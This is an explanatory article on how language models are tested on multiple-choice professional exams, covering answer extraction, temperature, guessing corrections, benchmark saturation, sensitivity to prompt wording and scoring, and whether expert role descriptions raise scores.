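# Testing language models on specialist exam questions: prompt wording, role descriptions, explained answers and what the scores mean

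## How a language model sits a multiple-choice exam

Language models, which are computer programs that generate text, are commonly tested on exams that people sit, such as medical licensing exams, bar exams and graduate physics exams. Much of this material is multiple-choice. A tester sends the model one question at a time, compares the option it picks with the official answer and reports the percentage correct. Companies, researchers and journalists read that percentage as a measure of expertise. But it depends on more than the model. It also depends on the wording of the question, any role the prompt gives the model to play, whether the model writes out reasoning before it answers, the rule used to extract the answer from its response, and how much the options alone reveal about the answer.

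### One question, from paper to mark

Wang, Holmes and colleagues (2024), in *A recent evaluation on the performance of LLMs on radiation oncology physics*, tested five models on 100 questions about the physics of cancer radiotherapy. One question was "Which of the following particles cannot be accelerated by an electric field?", with the options (a) neutrons, (b) protons, (c) electrons and (d) positrons. An electric field accelerates only charged particles, and neutrons are the only option without a charge, so the answer is (a).

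The stem is the question without its options, and the key is the option the exam counts as correct. The wrong options are distractors, which Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025) define in *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* as plausible-sounding choices that test for misunderstandings. Positrons are a distractor here because someone who half remembers that a positron is related to the electron might well pick that option.

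The model receives a prompt, a text that usually has two parts. The system message comes first and holds standing instructions, usually from the developer or the tester. It might set the format of the reply or contain a role description (also called a persona), such as "You are an expert in physics". The user message holds the question. In Wang and colleagues' test, it consisted of one line asking the model to solve a radiation oncology physics problem, followed by the stem and the options. They sent each question separately, so the prompt for one question contained nothing from the others.

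The model then generates a response, which may be a single letter or three paragraphs about charge and force that end in "so the answer is (a)". Converting that text into one option is called answer extraction. Wang and colleagues had a second language model extract the letters, then checked them by hand. A letter that matches the key earns one mark, and any other letter earns none. Accuracy is the number of marks divided by the number of questions.

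Wang and colleagues ran the whole exam five times and reported the mean score. They shuffled the answer options before each run because they had already published the exam, and the models' training data might have included it, a problem testers call contamination. In one question, the option "neutrons" moved from (a) to (b), then to (d), (b) and (c). A model that had memorized only the letter of each answer would lose marks once the letters changed.

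### How the response comes about

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. The model uses all the text so far to calculate a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software picks one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the end of the text, and then the process repeats. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes GPT-4 as a model pre-trained to predict the next token in a document.

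Suppose the response to the neutron question has got as far as "The answer is (", and the model gives the next token a probability of 60% for a, 20% for b and 10% each for c and d. (The numbers are invented.) Temperature is the setting that controls how strictly the software favours the likeliest token. At a temperature of 1 it draws tokens at exactly these rates, and four runs in ten end in a wrong answer. At any other temperature T above zero, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

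p′ᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

At a temperature of 2, the share of option a drops to 42%. It rises to 86% at 0.5 and to above 99.99% at 0.1. Wang and colleagues used 0.1 for four of their models, avoiding 0 because that setting means different things in different systems. The fifth, OpenAI's o1-preview, had a fixed temperature of 1.

A low temperature makes a model's answers consistent, but not necessarily correct. If the model had put the 60% probability on protons, the wrong answer, it would have chosen protons nearly every time. Changing the temperature can have little effect on an exam score. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, varied it on the multiple-choice part of the US bar exam and found no significant change.

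The order of a response matters because each token depends on the ones before it. A model that gives the letter first calculates it from the prompt alone, while a model that first writes that neutrons carry no charge calculates the letter from both the prompt and that sentence. In an answer-only response, the model is allowed to show only the chosen option. In an explained response, it writes out reasoning before naming its option.

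Developers train reasoning models, largely by rewarding outputs that end in correct answers, to write out their working before the visible reply. The software keeps this hidden reasoning separate from the reply. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) compared eight such models and found that they expose the reasoning in different ways. OpenAI's GPT-5 returns only a summary, while DeepSeek-R1 returns the full text in a separate field. Only GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 allowed Ku to switch the reasoning off. Telling a reasoning model to reply with one letter therefore shortens what the tester sees but may leave all the working in place. For a model without hidden reasoning, such as the older GPT-3.5, the same instruction removes the working altogether.

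### Accuracy, chance and guessing

The chance level is the expected score from picking options at random. For each question, it is one divided by the number of options, or 25% with four options and 10% with ten. When the number of options varies, an exam's chance level is the average across its questions. Two of the 100 physics questions have a fifth option, which lowers that exam's chance level from 25% to 24.9%.

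A score of 60% therefore means different things on different exams. Suppose a test-taker knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest. With a chance level of c, the accuracy a will be about k + (1 − k)c. Solving for k gives the usual correction for guessing:

k = (a − c) / (1 − c)

With four options, a score of 60% corrected for guessing is (0.60 − 0.25) / 0.75, or 47%. The test-taker knew about 47 answers in 100 and got another 13 right by luck. With ten options, the corrected score is (0.60 − 0.10) / 0.90, or 56%, and only about four marks came from luck. Deducting a third of a mark for each wrong answer with four options, or a ninth with ten, has the same effect. Balepur and colleagues list this negative marking among the scoring methods that deter guessing, though they note that exams for people rarely use such methods.

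| Accuracy | Corrected, four options | Corrected, ten options |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7% | 22% |
| 60% | 47% | 56% |
| 95% | 93% | 94% |

The correction matters most near the bottom of the scale and hardly at all near the top. It is also accurate only if the guesses are blind, and often they aren't. A candidate who can rule out two of four options on every question, and then guesses between the other two, will score 50% on average. The formula turns that into 33%, although the candidate didn't know the answer to any of the questions.

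A score far below chance usually points to a fault in the procedure. In Vals AI's *MedQA*, a ranking of models on US medical licensing questions, the model Command R+ scored 2.65%. Random guessing would score about 25% on questions with four options, like the sample Vals AI prints. Vals AI notes that Command R+ struggled to give its answers in the required format and sometimes left out the letter, so the score is a poor measure of its medical knowledge.

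### Why testers use exams

Multiple-choice testing began as a way to save labour. Balepur and colleagues trace its history from a 1914 reading test by Frederick Kelly in Kansas, through the US Army's much larger intelligence tests of 1917, to the automatic grading systems that researchers built with IBM. Marking is just as much of an obstacle with language models. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) uses multiple choice because free text is notoriously hard to evaluate and has no standard metric. Professional exams are also attractive because they have a syllabus that people in the field recognise and records of how human candidates did.

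Hendrycks and colleagues built MMLU, which became the standard test. It has 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Students collected the questions from free online sources, and some are practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. The largest version of GPT-3 scored 43.9%, about 19 percentage points above the 25% expected from guessing. The three smaller versions scored about 25%. Crowd workers without special training scored 34.5%. The researchers estimated that experts would score 89.8%, using the 95th-percentile candidate's score on the real exams where they had it and an educated guess where they did not.

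Less than three years later, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU, and also published its results on many human exams. Its result on the Uniform Bar Exam, which many US states use to license lawyers, made headlines. GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400, which OpenAI described as "around the top 10% of test takers". Its predecessor, GPT-3.5, had scored in the bottom 10%.

Martínez could find no source for that percentile in OpenAI's report. A chart from a February sitting in Illinois gave a similar figure, but most people who sit the exam in February have already failed it in July. A percentile depends on the comparison group, so the group should be stated. Against July candidates, the same 298 points put GPT-4 at about the 68th percentile. Against first-time candidates it was at about the 62nd, and among those who passed, about the 48th. Essays, which make up half of the exam, lowered GPT-4's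 overall percentile. On the multiple-choice half alone, Martínez put it at the 79th percentile of first-time candidates.

### Where models stand in 2026

These results are now out of date. The best-known successor to MMLU for hard science is GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level questions with four options each. According to Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, experts with PhDs scored 65% and skilled non-experts with web access scored 34%. In Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* ranking of 1 September 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview leads with 95.45% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol follows with 95.20%, a gap of about half a question. Seventeen models score above 92%. GPT-3.5 is near the bottom with 30.56%, or 7% after the correction for guessing.

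Scores on other professional exams have also risen. The top score on the medical licensing questions was 96.52% in April 2026, compared with 58.47% for GPT-3.5. Ku reports that Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, answered all 77 questions of an official US law school admission test correctly. That test dates from April 2025, after the model's training data ends. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the best models meet or exceed the human baseline on MMLU and have reached or approached it on GPQA Diamond.

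Researchers call a test saturated when top scores are so high that it no longer distinguishes the best models. Akhtar and Reuel (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, found high or very high saturation in 29 of the 60 benchmarks they studied. Vals AI has stopped running both GPQA Diamond and the medical questions on new models for this reason. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) declares obsolete all benchmarks built from text-only questions that are easy to grade and that a human expert can do within hours. One response has been to make the old format harder. According to LLM Stats' *MMLU-Pro* listing, MMLU-Pro has ten options per question where MMLU has four, which lowers the expected score from guessing to 10%.

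Saturation limits how much a prompt can raise a score. A model that scores 95% can gain at most five points, so an experiment in which a change of wording adds ten points must have used a weaker model or a harder exam. A bad prompt can still lower a strong model's score. Weaker models also remain in the rankings. GPT-4o Mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, scores 44% on GPQA Diamond, so its score has room to rise or fall.

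### What the tester has to decide

Two testers can give the same model the same questions and both report the percentage it got right, yet run different tests because they collect its answers differently. Hendrycks and colleagues ended their prompt to GPT-3 with "Answer:" and took whichever of the tokens A, B, C and D had the highest probability, so the model wrote no response. On exams designed for humans, OpenAI had GPT-4 write an explanation at a temperature of 0.3 and in most cases took the letter from that.

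Testing a new model on the neutron question and 99 others involves a series of such choices. The tester has to word the prompt, lay out the options and decide whether to add a role description. The tester then asks for either the letter alone or an explanation first, and needs a rule for extracting the letter from the response. The model may be able to pick the key without reading the stem, which the tester can check by showing it the options alone. If the model explains its answers, someone must judge whether the explanation shows how it reached them. Some of the questions may have leaked into the training data, and some of the keys may be wrong. The tester also decides how many questions to ask and how many times to run them before calling one score higher than another. Finally, the tester has to consider validity, the degree to which evidence supports a particular interpretation or use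 of a score, such as the view that a model with 90% on a physics exam could help to plan a patient's radiotherapy.

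## The wording and layout of the question prompt

The same stem and options can go into many different prompts. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, tested small language models with five templates. With a shortened version of the neutron question filled in, their baseline template gives this prompt:

```
Answer the following multiple-choice question.
Which particle can an electric field not accelerate?
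(a) neutrons
(b) protons
(c) electrons
(d) positrons
Answer with only the letter of the correct option.
Answer:
```

Another tester might begin with a system message: "These questions come from a certification exam in medical physics. Reply in the form 'The correct answer is' followed by a number." The user message would then be:

```
Example: What is the SI unit of absorbed dose?
1) sievert
2) gray
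3) becquerel
4) coulomb
The correct answer is 2.

Question: Which particle can an electric field not accelerate?
1) neutrons
2) protons
3) electrons
4) positrons
```

The second prompt is invented. Both prompts contain the same question and four options in the same order, and a physicist would pick neutrons either way. The second prompt also mentions an exam and a field, labels the options with numbers, and includes a worked example and an instruction to answer in a full sentence. Its instructions are in the system message, before the question, while those in the first prompt are in the user message, before and after the question.

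Changing the prompt can change a model's average score, which questions it gets right, or how several models rank. These effects are separate, so a score can stay at 88% while dozens of answers change, and two models can swap ranks when neither score has moved by more than a point.

### Formatting in 2023

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the punctuation, spacing, capitalization and list numbering of prompts. They sampled ten formats for each of 53 tasks, 19 of them multiple choice and the rest classification. For every model and task, they calculated the spread, the highest accuracy minus the lowest.

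The median spread was 7.5 percentage points. In the worst case, LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta, scored 76 points higher in one format than in another. Larger models, worked examples and instruction tuning (training a model to follow instructions) didn't remove the effect. Across a larger set of 320 formats, GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56.

The format could also change which model scored higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or the larger LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points in one format, there was a 14% chance that the other would lead by at least two points in a different format. A format that suited one model often didn't suit another, so testers couldn't solve the problem by choosing the best format and using it for every model.

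### Average scores since then

Small models were about as sensitive in 2026. Karmakar and Chatterjee compared ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with between 1 and 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Besides the baseline, one of their templates puts the instruction and the valid letters before the question, one adds three worked examples, one has no instruction and ends with "The answer is:", and one asks for step-by-step reasoning. Each model answered 500 questions from each of five tests. Two of the tests, ARC-Challenge (school science questions) and MMLU-Pro (ten options per question), were multiple-choice exams.

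The median spread across the ten models was 9.8 points on ARC-Challenge and 10.8 on MMLU-Pro. Individual spreads ranged from 1.4 points (Mistral-7B on MMLU-Pro) to 56.8 points (a small model derived from DeepSeek-R1, on ARC-Challenge). These figures exclude the step-by-step template, because the scoring program looked for a letter at the start of the reply and marked most of the reasoned answers wrong. The same scoring problem may explain much of the 56.8-point spread, since the DeepSeek-derived model tends to reason before it answers and its replies were limited to 32 tokens. The number of parameters did not correlate significantly with the spread on any of the five tests.

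Prompt wording changed the scores of stronger models much less. In *Prompting GPT-5 on Scrum Certification Questions*, Perkusich, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 on 993 practice questions for a certificate in Scrum, a method of organising software teams. One prompt gave only the question and its options, a second asked for brief reasoning first, and a third also required support from the Scrum Guide, the official rulebook. GPT-5 got 876, 880 and 885 questions right, or 88.2%, 88.6% and 89.1%. Perkusich and colleagues call the improvements modest but consistent. The total gain was nine questions, and GPT-5 would have scored above the certificate's 85% pass mark with any of the prompts.

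Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, tried five phrasings on 400 questions from the exam for Ukrainian judges. The original prompt introduced each question as part of a qualification test for judicial candidates. The other four cut the instruction to a minimum, left out the mention of the exam, gave the instruction in English above the Ukrainian question, or added an expert role. Across the five phrasings, scores varied by 0.5 points for OpenAI's GPT-5.6, 2.0 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 3.7 for Amazon's Nova Pro. Leaving out the mention of the exam raised Sonnet's score by 1.7 points and lowered Nova Pro's by 0.5. Replacing the Latin option letters with Cyrillic letters or numbers changed no score by more than 2.7 points.

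Ku found the same stability on 1,037 law school admission questions. None of the eight models' scores differed significantly between a bare question, an expert role and a constrained answer format. For GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, the data were precise enough to show that scores under the three prompts were equivalent to within two points. The small models' scores varied too much to support that conclusion.

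High scores explain only part of this stability. GPT-5.6 scored about 96% on the judges' exam, which left little room for improvement, but none of the five phrasings noticeably lowered its score either.

### System message or user message

Lavrenko (2026), in *Instruction Duplication as an Inference-Time Control Primitive*, varied where an instruction appeared in the prompts for 300 medical exam questions. The instruction was to work through eight headings, from the facts of the case to a final answer. Averaged over seven models, accuracy was 60.4% with the instruction in the system message, 59.6% with it before the question, 60.6% with it after the question and 60.9% without it. None of these differences was statistically significant.

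Where an instruction is placed has a clearer effect on whether models follow it. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) reports an experiment that put the same rules for an essay in either the system message or the user message. Moving the rules to the user message raised compliance by 6.6 points for Claude Haiku, lowered it by 8.7 points for Gemini Flash, and made no measurable difference for Claude Sonnet 5. The experiment used essays rather than exams, but exam testers also depend on compliance when they need every reply to contain a letter in brackets.

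Worked examples can help a model answer in the requested format, depending on where they appear in the prompt. Rouzegar and Makrehchi (2025), in *The Impact of Role Design in In-Context Learning for Large Language Models*, gave older models three solved questions, either as text inside the user message or as earlier exchanges in the conversation. On a test of everyday knowledge, GPT-3.5 used the requested format 20% of the time with the first arrangement and 100% of the time with the second. Its score rose only from 69 to 73, because they also extracted answers from replies in the wrong format. Had they marked those replies wrong, GPT-3.5 would have appeared to know far less when the examples were in the user message.

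### Why an average can hide changed answers

Suppose a model takes an exam of n questions under two prompts. It gets b questions right only under prompt A and c questions right only under prompt B. All the others get the same mark both times. Then

difference in score = (b − c) / n

share of marks that change = (b + c) / n

If b and c are both 50 on an exam of 1,000 questions, the scores are identical although 10% of the marks have changed.

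Lavrenko's experiment also tested two copies of the instruction in different pairs of places. The models gave 3,793 correct answers out of 6,300 with either one copy or two, but the number of correct answers changed in 341 of the 2,100 combinations of model and question. Two copies did better in 170 of these and one copy in 171.

On the Scrum test, changing the prompt also turned some wrong answers into right ones and some right answers into wrong ones. GPT-5 answered 920 of the 993 questions correctly under at least one prompt and failed 161 under at least one. These counts add up to 1,081, which is 88 more than the number of questions, so GPT-5 got 88 questions right under some prompts and wrong under others. The total scores of the best and worst prompts differed by only nine questions.

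Some answers change even when the wording stays the same. Ovcharov ran two Claude models through Amazon's service and again through Anthropic's own, with the same prompts and a temperature of 0. The question stems were hidden in this test, so the models were mostly guessing. Between 5% and 7% of the answer letters changed, but neither model's score moved by more than 0.2 points. A tester who wants to count the answers changed by a new wording should therefore run the old wording twice first.

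Wording can have a large effect on a model's success rate on a single question. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Science Report 1*, asked GPT-4o each GPQA Diamond question 100 times with "Please answer the following question" and 100 times with "I order you to answer the following question". There was no significant difference across the whole exam, but the success rate differed by 61 percentage points on one question and by 63 in the opposite direction on another. Gaps that large are very unlikely to be due to chance with 100 runs per wording.

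This is probably because of how a model picks its tokens. A slightly different prompt won't change the answer if the model gives the key a probability of 98%, but it might if the key has 41% and a distractor has 40%. The word "please" doesn't favour keys over distractors in general, so the gains and losses tend to cancel out over many questions.

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, turned this into a measure. For each question i, let pᵢ be the share of prompts under which the model answers correctly, and let p̄ be the average of these shares. The variance of all the marks splits into two parts:

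p̄(1 − p̄) = variance of pᵢ + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

The variance of pᵢ comes from some questions being consistently easier than others. The remaining term comes from questions whose mark depends on the prompt. Two models can both score 50% under every prompt but differ in how much of their variance the prompt accounts for. If a model always gets the same half of the questions right, the prompt accounts for none of its variance. If it gets each question right under half of the prompts, the prompt accounts for all of it.

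Romanou and colleagues put the prompt's share at more than 25% for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and at about half for most of the open-weight models. These are upper limits because the researchers ran each prompt only once, so the figures include answers that would have changed even with the same prompt. Many of their variants also alter the question itself, by adding typing errors or deleting spaces.

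### How much of the sensitivity comes from scoring

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that testers have blamed models for faults in the scoring. Many earlier experiments compared the probabilities of the answer options, as the original MMLU test did, or searched the reply for a fixed pattern. Either method can fail when a new prompt leads the model to phrase the right answer differently. Hua and colleagues gave seven models 12 prompt templates and had another language model judge whether each reply matched the answer key.

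On ARC-Challenge, the score of Gemma-2, a small Google model, ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template when answers were scored by option probabilities. The standard deviation across templates was 28 points, compared with half a point when the judge scored the answers.

They also measured how well the order of the models held up, using Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (K(K² − 1))

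Here K is the number of models and d is the change in one model's rank between two prompts. A value of 1 means the order stayed the same, and a value near 0 means the two orders are unrelated. With four models, swapping two neighbouring models gives 0.8. The correlations below are averages over all pairs of templates for the same four open-weight models. For the last column, people marked Gemma-2's answers to 50 questions from each exam.

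| Exam | Rank correlation, option probabilities | Rank correlation, judge model | Questions with the same mark under all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |

Results on the easy science exams support the argument well. On GPQA Diamond, the only graduate-level exam of the three, better scoring helped, but the ranking of the models was still unstable. For almost half of the sampled questions, the mark changed under at least one template, even though people marked the answers and the software always chose the most likely token.

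*Brittlebench* also offers evidence that scoring is not most of the problem. Romanou and colleagues tested GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on six multiple-choice exams, including MMLU and GPQA. The worst of several paraphrases lowered GPT-5's score by 5.7 points on average and Claude's by 0.4. Typing errors and similar damage lowered their scores by up to 9.3 and 6.5 points respectively. These figures probably overstate the effect of ordinary rewording, because they compare the clean prompt with the worst variant of each kind and GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning. The models also had to reply with a letter, so scoring may still have played a part.

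The wording of a judge model's own prompt can also affect the results. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), judges marked four models' answers to reading questions, and rewording the judge's instructions changed the models' ranking in 43% of comparisons. This matters less for multiple choice, where the judge only has to match the chosen option to the key. When Hua and colleagues repeated the ARC-Challenge marking with a different judge, no model's average score changed by more than a point.

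### Why rankings move more easily than scores

Two models are more likely to swap ranks when their scores are close. When Hua and colleagues added three stronger commercial models to the four small ones on GPQA Diamond, the rank correlation rose from 0.50 to 0.90. The prompts were the same, but the new models probably scored far enough above the small ones to stay ahead of them.

Models in the middle of a ranking often have similar scores, so a small change in score can move a model several places. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of 15 models for the German public sector, the median model's overall score varied by 0.034 between prompts, about 14% of the 0.242 gap between the best and worst models, yet some models moved by as many as seven places. In *Brittlebench*, a single alteration changed the order of six open-weight models in 63% of cases. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make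 benchmarking unreliable* (2025) reports similar instability on questions about images, where none of seven models kept the same rank across 48 equivalent formats.

Karmakar and Chatterjee found that Mistral-7B averaged about 28% on MMLU-Pro and Qwen-2.5-7B about 26%, but Qwen's score varied by 19 points between prompt templates. A tester who used only one template could therefore report either model as the better one.

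Rewording the prompt can also matter among the top models, whose scores are stable but very close together. Rewording the instruction changed GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the judges' exam by 0.5 points, twice the gap between it and the leader on GPQA Diamond.

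## Role descriptions and expert personas

A tester can easily add a role description to an exam prompt by writing "You are an expert in physics" above the neutron question, without changing the stem, the options or the answer format. AI companies recommend the technique. *Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) notes that Google's guide for developers advises users to assign a role, Anthropic's documentation offers the template "You are an expert AI tax analyst", and OpenAI's suggests "You are a world-class Python developer". Most experiments have found that roles like these don't reliably raise exam scores. If they did, every score obtained without one would understate what the model can do.

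### Why a role might help, and why it might not

A model learned to continue text partly from the writing of physicists and partly from that of people who half remember their school physics. Mentioning an expert in the prompt should make the continuation more like what an expert would write. As a rough picture, let w be the weight that the prompt gives to expert-like text, e the accuracy of that text and u the accuracy of ordinary text. Then

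P(correct) = w·e + (1 − w)·u

Suppose, using invented numbers, that e is 95% and u is 50%. If the bare question gives a w of 0.6, the model is right 77% of the time, and a role that raises w to 0.9 brings this to 90.5%. But developers train chat models to answer correctly whether or not the prompt mentions an expert, so w may already be close to 1. At 0.98, the model is right 94.1% of the time. Even a perfect expert role would then add less than a percentage point, while an ignorant role that lowered w to 0.5 would lower accuracy by nearly 22 points.

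A role also adds no knowledge. If a model never learned that neutrons carry no charge, calling it a physicist won't supply the fact. The role might even lower the model's score, because the model may imitate how experts sound instead of recalling what they know. It may also phrase its reply in a way the scoring program can't read, or decline a question outside its supposed field.

Adding a role to a prompt also changes its wording, and rewording alone can change a model's answers. To control for this, *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?* (2024) compares 162 personas, ranging from a basketball player to Fidel Castro, with paraphrases of "helpful assistant" written by GPT-4. If a persona changes a score no more than a paraphrase does, the change may come from the rewording rather than the persona.

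### Early gains and an early null result

The best-known positive result comes from Kong, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Role-Play Prompting*. They tested GPT-3.5 on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems with five options each. The model scored 53.5% without a role and 63.8% with one, a gain of 26 questions out of 254.

Kong and colleagues first told the model that it was an excellent maths teacher and that the user was one of its students. They sampled several replies to this message, chose the most immersive by hand, and put the message and that reply before every question. The chosen reply included a promise to explain mathematical concepts correctly and clearly. When the prompt contained only "From now on, you are a math teacher" and a request to answer the question, the model scored 57.1%, so the plain role accounted for about a third of the gain.

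Some professions that require no special skill in algebra also raised the model's score. Kong and colleagues used the same two-step method to cast the model as a police officer and as a farmer. It scored 59.8% in each role, a gain more than half as large as the maths teacher's. It scored 56.3% as a doctor, 51.6% as a careless student and 45.3% as a beginner at maths.

Kong and colleagues think the role prompts the model to reason in writing, or to do it better. The clearest evidence comes from a puzzle that involves joining the last letters of several words. Without the role, GPT-3.5 usually answered without showing any steps and got 23.8% right. With the role, it wrote out the steps and got 84.2%. On AQuA, it already reasoned without being told to, and adding "Let's think step by step" raised its score by only 0.4 points, so the gain from the role is harder to explain there.

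Leonard Salewski and colleagues reported in 2023 that models did better with roles from a question's own field than with roles from other fields. Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Personas*, point out that this experiment did not test models without a role. The result could therefore mean that the right expert role helps, that the wrong one hurts, or both.

Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023), in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, did include that condition. They tested a different set of 162 roles, including occupations such as teacher and driver and relationships such as mother and friend. They used only questions with objective answers, because on subjective tasks it is hard to tell whether a role has improved a response or only changed it. Adding a role to the system message did not reliably improve accuracy.

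### Expert, mismatched and ignorant roles on hard exams

Basil and colleagues repeated the comparison with harder questions and newer models. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini, o4-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash on all 198 GPQA Diamond questions and on 300 MMLU-Pro questions from engineering, law and chemistry. Each model answered each question 25 times under each prompt, at a temperature of 1, giving 4,950 replies per model and prompt on GPQA Diamond and 7,500 on MMLU-Pro.

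The prompts were a baseline, eight "world-class" expert roles in subjects from physics to history, and three roles with little knowledge: a layperson with no special training, a young child who sometimes mixes things up, and a toddler "who thinks the moon is made of cheese".

On GPQA Diamond, no expert role significantly improved any model's score. Basil and colleagues compared experts in the question's own field (a physicist for a physics question), a neighbouring field (a mathematician) and an unrelated one (an economist), and none beat the baseline. On MMLU-Pro, expert roles didn't significantly improve scores for five of the six models, and scores fell significantly in nine comparisons.

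The exception was Gemini 2.0 Flash, which did better on MMLU-Pro with five of the expert roles. The engineering expert role raised its score by 8.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.3 to 14.8. Gemini 2.5 Flash, from the same family, showed no such gain, but it scored 9.8 points higher on GPQA when told that it was a young child. Basil and colleagues think both results are probably quirks of the models. Each score is based on thousands of replies, so random variation between replies can't easily explain gaps this large. The wide intervals mostly reflect the small number of questions, and a different set of questions might give a much smaller gain or none.

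Ignorant roles more often lowered scores. On GPQA, o4-mini did worse than the baseline in all three ignorant roles, and GPT-4o did worse as a toddler. This is consistent with the idea that a model already answers much as an expert would, so a role can only lower its score. Because o4-mini is a reasoning model, its results also show that hidden reasoning doesn't prevent a role from lowering a model's score.

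### Does the null result hold up?

One weakness of this experiment is that its baseline prompt already contained a compliment. Basil and colleagues used GPQA's default system prompt, which reads "You are a very intelligent assistant, who follows instructions directly." The comparison therefore measures the effect of naming an expert instead of giving a general compliment, but not whether the compliment itself had raised the score.

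In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) tested four small models on MMLU with the default system message and again with an empty one. Emptying the message lowered scores by 0.4 points for Qwen2.5-7B, 1.1 and 2.1 points for two models derived from DeepSeek-R1, and 4.4 points for Llama-3.1-8B. The default messages contain more than a role (Llama's is about safety), and the models are much weaker than o4-mini. Still, the losses suggest that a baseline with a standing description isn't always equivalent to one without.

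The lack of a significant gain also doesn't prove that the gain is zero. The two intervals above extend about six or seven points on either side of the estimate, so the experiment could easily miss a real improvement of two points, which would be enough to reorder the models at the top of the GPQA ranking.

A third possible objection is that one or two sentences are too little to turn a model into an expert. People who use roles at work often write much longer ones, with procedures and mistakes to avoid. Kassis (2026), in *Scientific Agents*, tested this with a public library of 503 professional profiles. The median profile has about 2,500 words on how a specialist frames problems, which tools to use and what to check before finishing. The bioinformatician's profile, for example, includes an instruction to state the version of the reference genome used.

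Kassis gave Gemini 3.8 Flash questions from nine scientific tests, most of them multiple choice, under five system prompts, keeping the user message the same. After repeating failed calls, he had answers under all five prompts for 4,488 questions. The table lists what each comparison with the full profile can reveal and the average difference in accuracy across the nine tests.

| Prompt compared with the full profile | What the comparison tests | Profile minus this prompt |
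|---|---|---|
| "You are a helpful assistant." | Whether the profile helps at all | −0.6 points |
| The profile's opening sentence, which names the role | Whether detailed instructions add anything to the role | −0.5 points |
| A long guide to scientific rigour that names no field | Whether specialist content adds anything to general advice | −0.9 points |
| A profile of similar length from another field | Whether the profession has to match the question | −0.3 points |

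The 95% interval for the difference between the full profile and the helpful assistant runs from −1.5 to +0.2 points, so the full profile is unlikely to raise this model's average score on these tests by even one point. In the table, the one-sentence role scored about 0.1 points below the helpful assistant. The profile from the wrong profession scored slightly higher than the profile from the right one.

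As Kassis acknowledges, the controls differ from the full profile in several ways at once, so they can't isolate the effect of length or tone. The helpful assistant is also a mild role. Kassis works for K-Dense, the company that made the profiles, but that would have given Kassis more reason to find a benefit than to report none.

A successful call cost 2.2 to 4.5 times as much with the profiles as with the helpful assistant. The profiles added between 4,281 and 5,573 tokens to each prompt, and the model generated 1.5 to 2.3 times as much text, including its reasoning.

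Unexpectedly, calls with long prompts failed less often. On SuperGPQA, a test with up to ten options per question, errors at the model's provider caused 27.9% of first calls to fail with the helpful assistant prompt, 14.3% with the one-sentence role and about 1% with any of the three long prompts. A tester who counted failed calls as wrong answers would have measured 54.0% for the helpful assistant and 71.6% for the full profile, and might have attributed the 17.6-point gap to expertise. The general guide and the mismatched profile would have scored 72.2% and 71.9%, so the gap did not come from naming the right profession. Kassis doesn't know why longer prompts failed less often. After he repeated the failed calls, the gap between the helpful assistant and the full profile shrank to 0.8 points.

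The model did worse with long profiles when it had to analyse data with software tools. On 60 bioinformatics problems, each run three times, Gemini solved 56.7% with the helpful assistant prompt and 46.7% with the bioinformatician's profile. This was partly because the software sent the profile again at every step, which used up the token allowance. Of the 180 attempts with the profile, 88 ran out of tokens or time, compared with 61 without it.

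In results from other current models, expert roles also had little effect on exam scores. An expert role was among the five phrasings that changed GPT-5.6's score on the Ukrainian judges' exam by no more than half a point. Ku's law school test is weaker evidence about the effect of roles, because its role prompt also included an instruction to reason.

### Studies that still find gains

In *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Khan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) report gains of up to 44 points from prompts that combined an expert role with an instruction to think step by step. They tested 20 non-reasoning models on seven question sets, comparing these prompts with the bare question and with the step-by-step instruction alone.

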